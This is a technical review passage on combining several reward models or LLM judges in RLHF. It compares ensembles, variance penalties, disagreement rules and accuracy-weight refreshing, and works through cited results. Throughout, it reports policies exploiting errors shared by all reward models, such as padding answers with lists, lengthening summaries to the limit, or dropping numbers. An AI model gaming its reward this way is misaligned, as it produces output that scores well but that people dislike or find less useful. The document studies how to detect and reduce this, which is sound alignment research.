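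Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and found a smaller benefit. When reward models with 3 billion parameters chose among summaries, the win rates over the starting model's summaries were:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The ensembles in this table used the mean, which usually did about as well as any other rule. The minimum was generally worse. Results for cautious rules may differ because of the labels. Random flips don't favour any particular style, and they are likely to affect each reward model somewhat differently. Human labels also contain consistent biases, which every model can learn.

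These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. Evaluation with a separate language model not trained on those preferences showed more over-optimisation in the policies trained with reinforcement learning. The larger reward model had probably learned some of the same errors as the ensembles.

Ramé and colleagues tested parameter averaging on summaries, using a large language model to label the training pairs and judge the results. A policy trained with the averaged reward model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. Averaging more reward models, up to ten, improved the policy and delayed the fall in quality, but didn't prevent it.

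They argue that averaging parameters is also more robust to wrong labels than averaging scores. Each training run memorises wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the parameters weakens what is specific to one run and keeps what the runs share. But the runs can also share a bias, which averaging would keep.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the minimum rule to DPO. Its method trains several policies, treats each as an estimate of the reward, and uses the lowest estimate for each response to define the final policy.

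The ensemble results also raise a doubt about HyRe, whose 100 heads share almost the whole network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate small adjustments to the network resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate output heads. HyRe's heads may therefore share too many errors to protect a policy during long training, even though their accuracies differ widely on some datasets.

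### Errors that every source shares

Eisenstein and colleagues found several errors that ensembles did not fix. In the helpfulness task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data, but about half of the policy's responses after training against the ensemble. In the summary task, the policy's summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual consistency, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer places for errors.

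Simple algebra shows why no weighting can remove an error that affects every source equally. Let source $i$'s score be $r_i = q + c + u_i$, where $q$ is true quality, $c$ is the shared error and $u_i$ is the source's own error. If the weights sum to 1, the combined reward is

$$\sum_i w_i r_i = q + c + \sum_i w_i u_i$$

The weights affect only the last term. The shared error cancels from the difference between any two sources' scores, so penalizing disagreement doesn't reduce it either.

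*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the scores alone can't reveal an error shared by every source. If the true quality is $q$ and the shared error is $c$, each source gives exactly the scores it would give if the true quality were $q + c$ and there were no shared error. Detecting the error therefore requires outside evidence, such as human labels.

Shared errors also limit what a larger ensemble can do. For $J$ sources with equal error variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ between their errors, the variance of the average error is

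$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

In the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 responses, with normally distributed errors, this gives:

| Reward | Error variance | True quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 1.77 |
| Five models, independent errors | 0.2 | 2.29 |
| Five models, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.98 |
| 100 models, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.505 | 2.04 |
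| A perfect reward | 0 | 2.51 |

With correlated errors, going from five models to 100 adds only 0.06. Learned weights could still help if some sources are less prone to the shared error. In the helpfulness task, the share of lists reached about 50% for three of the five reward models, which suggests that the other two encouraged lists less. But labels from the original dataset would not have favoured those two for that reason, because lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses. Only labels on the trained policy's responses could have shown which models overvalued lists.

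When developers know what the shared error is, they can correct it directly. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to answer medical questions, with a language model judging the answers. When the judge was GPT-4o mini, 43% of the trained policy's answers reached a 4,000-character limit, compared with 4% before training. Adding a length penalty during training cut this to 0.2% without lowering the policy's score on medical questions.

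### Keeping disagreement as a warning

The minimum and the variance penalty use disagreement as a warning, but the warning fades as accuracy weighting concentrates on one source.

The obvious combination is a weighted mean with a penalty for weighted variance:

$$\bar r_w - \lambda \sum_i w_i (r_i - \bar r_w)^2, \qquad \bar r_w = \sum_i w_i r_i$$

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, give a theoretical basis for penalties of this kind. They treat the reward as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards, but pays a cost for moving far from the original distribution. If the original distribution gives source $i$'s score the probability $w_i$, the resulting reward is

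$$-\beta \ln \sum_i w_i\, e^{-r_i/\beta}$$

A large $\beta$ heavily penalizes the adversary's changes, and the formula approaches the weighted mean. As $\beta$ shrinks to zero, the formula approaches the lowest score from any source with a positive weight. In between, it is roughly the weighted mean minus the weighted variance divided by $2\beta$, which is exact if the rewards are normally distributed.

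Suppose one source scores a response at 2 and another scores it at −1. With $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the combined rewards are:

| Weights | Weighted mean | With variance penalty | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.63 | −0.36 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.70 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.97 | 1.93 | 1.83 |

The two sources disagree by 3 points in every row, but the variance penalty shrinks from 1.13 to 0.04 as the weights concentrate on one source. A weighted penalty therefore fails to protect the policy when the reward relies most heavily on one source. One remedy is to use the learned weights for the mean and equal weights for the penalty, which gives a reward of 0.58 when the mean weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The developer would first have to remove sources that are no better than chance, or their mistakes would lower the reward of good responses.

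The variance penalty can also be too severe. With equal weights and $\lambda = 2$, the reward in this example is −4, although neither source scored the response below −1. The full formula never gives a reward below the lowest score. But Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because the full formula is sensitive to a single low score when $\beta$ is small. Even the variance is hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, the typical error is about 71% of the true variance.

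*Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024) leaves the average reward unchanged but restricts how far the policy can move towards or away from responses on which the reward models disagree. In a simulation with known rewards, this cut the standard deviation of the policy's true reward from 0.13 to 0.04 without lowering its average.

In the example that motivates the method, ten identically trained reward models give very different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. Part of that spread may come from arbitrary offsets in the models' scores, which a developer should remove before treating the differences as uncertainty.

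No one appears to have tested combining a mean weighted by measured accuracy with a penalty for weighted variance. Hahami and colleagues' paper is purely theoretical, and the other ensembles here weight every reward model equally.

### Dropping the cases where judges disagree

Liu and colleagues ran the closest experiment, using a method called RaRE that combines weighting with a disagreement rule. Their policy, a language model with 4 billion parameters, writes eight answers to each prompt. Two language models grade every answer against a list of criteria, and training favours answers that score above the average of the eight.

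RaRE weights each of its two judges by confidence. A judge that puts nearly all its probability on one grade gets more weight than one that spreads it over several. If the two judges' grades differ by more than a set amount, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the group's average reward, so the answer has no direct effect on training.

The scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, were:

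| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain mean, disagreements dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, disagreements dropped | 0.364 |

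Dropping disagreements raised the score by 0.040 for the first pair of judges and 0.034 for the second. Without this step, neither pair beat its better judge. But dropping disagreements from a plain mean of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini gave a score of 0.295, well below either judge alone.

Chance differences between training runs may explain much of this. When the researchers tested different thresholds on 1,000 of the HealthBench prompts, dropping no answers gave a score of 0.314, dropping 2% gave 0.273, and dropping 5% gave 0.330. It is hard to see why dropping 2% would do so much harm if dropping 5% helps. The reported confidence intervals reflect the choice of test prompts but not the differences between training runs. The researchers also chose the threshold using prompts from the benchmark itself, which favours RaRE slightly.

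They took more care with a set of difficult science questions, choosing the threshold on separate questions and training each policy five times. RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, but the difference was not significant.

Two other ways of using confidence scored below the starting model's 0.266 on the 1,000 prompts. Following only the more confident judge gave 0.198, and weighting each judge by the probability of its most likely grade gave 0.214, compared with 0.336 for RaRE's formula. If one judge is 90% sure of a grade and the other is 60% sure, with the rest of each judge's probability on the next grade, the first judge gets 60% of the weight under the second method and 53% under RaRE's. That difference seems too small to explain the drop from 0.336 to 0.214, so concentrated weights may not be the reason for the low scores.

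RaRE also measures confidence, not accuracy, so it doesn't show how accuracy weights would perform. Its disagreement rule can reduce safety. If one judge correctly gives a dangerous answer a low grade and the other misses the danger, RaRE discards the case instead of penalising the answer. The minimum rule would keep the low grade.

### Do more accurate reward models train better policies?

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model's usefulness for training depends on reward variance as well as accuracy. Reward variance is how much one reward model's scores vary across the policy's responses to the same prompt, not how much different reward models disagree. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write, it provides little training signal, even if it ranks those responses perfectly.

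The time needed to improve the policy by a given amount has a proven lower limit proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so dividing the variance by eight doubles this limit.

In their main experiment, a high-quality reward model supplied the true preferences. The researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between the true rewards while keeping the order. With all the rewards on a common scale, four of the six had:

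| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the existing dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses, and −0.51 with accuracy on the existing dataset. It correlated most strongly with an average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94.

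The negative correlations come from only six reward models, including one designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy matters more in longer training, when policies trained on imperfect rewards stop improving sooner and can get worse. In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the responses counts, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

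The table also shows why it is risky to learn weights from an old dataset. Of the three imperfect models, the one trained only on existing responses was the most accurate on the dataset but the least accurate on the policy's responses. An accuracy update that used the dataset would have favoured that model.

Razin and colleagues tested four public reward models on several language models. The most accurate reward model was not always the best to train with, and the best choice depended on the language model. Training with the highest-variance reward model increased the scores it assigned the most, but it was inaccurate, so true quality didn't rise as much. A weighting of reward models that suits one language model may therefore be wrong for another.

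The loss used to learn the weights can affect how much of a problem low reward variance is. Suppose one reward model always ranks pairs correctly but gives the winner a probability of only 0.55, while another is right 75% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.75. With 0–1 error, the first model gets nearly all the weight, and the combined reward has very small gaps between responses. With squared loss, the second model has a slightly lower loss, 0.188 against 0.203. Calibrating the first model would widen its gaps and let the system use its better ranking.

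Razin and colleagues suggest that using several reward models lowers the risk of a flat reward, since some models may give different scores to responses that others score alike. However, averaging can create a flat reward when the models have opposite preferences, like the helpfulness and harmlessness models in HyRe's experiments. After setting the weights, a developer should therefore check the variance of the combined reward on the policy's own responses.

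### Refreshing the weights during training

A system can keep its weights up to date by collecting new labels as the policy changes:

1. Pause training after a set number of steps.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to each of several hundred prompts.
3. Ask people which response in each pair is better.
4. Score every source on these pairs and update the weights.
5. Resume training with the new combined reward.

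Updating the weights on new pairs can catch a policy that is exploiting one source. That source gives high scores to responses people dislike, so its accuracy on the new pairs falls and it loses weight. The system has to discount older losses, for instance with fixed share, or a large lead from the original dataset will outweigh a few hundred new pairs.

By the earlier estimate, it takes about 320 labeled pairs to tell apart two reward models that disagree on 20% of pairs and differ by 5 points in accuracy. Ten refreshes would take about 3,200 labels, or about 7% of the number of prompts Coste and colleagues used to train their reward models.

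If people labeled only the pairs on which the two models disagree, each refresh would take about 64 labels, or 640 in total. But these labels can't reveal errors the models share, because the models agree on those pairs. Some labels should therefore go to randomly chosen pairs. About 90 are enough to notice a fall in the ensemble's accuracy from 75% to 65%.

Even then, accuracy can fall for a harmless reason, because two responses from a well-trained policy may be so similar that people also find it harder to choose between them. A more direct test is to have people compare the current policy's responses with the starting model's. If the combined reward keeps rising while people stop preferring the new responses, the policy is over-optimising. New weights will help only if some source already ranks those responses correctly. Otherwise the developer has to retrain the reward models, add a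 new one or stop training.

Collecting more pairs at the start is a poor substitute for refreshing. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how much improvement a fixed set of $M$ preference pairs can support. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the starting policy, and $p$ is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the data are the limit, ten times as many pairs support only about 2.3 more units of divergence. If $p$ is ignored, going from 10,000 pairs to 100,000 raises the maximum gain by about 12%.

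They tested this form with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on up to 300,000 pairs. The form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. But all the pairs came from the starting policy, and the theorem assumes that the choice of pairs doesn't depend on the rewards. Refreshing breaks that assumption because earlier labels have shaped the policy that generates the new responses. The limit therefore doesn't apply, and a few thousand labels collected during training could be more useful than many times that number collected beforehand.

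Refreshing the accuracy weights needs no separate labelling budget when users supply the outcomes, as customers do in Hao and Duan's first system, but people then use each new policy before anyone has checked it. Ramé and colleagues point out that paying annotators to label new responses continuously is expensive, which is one reason they prefer to make the reward model more robust beforehand. No one seems to have published a direct comparison, which would train one policy with refreshed accuracy weights and another with fixed weights, using the same total number of labels.
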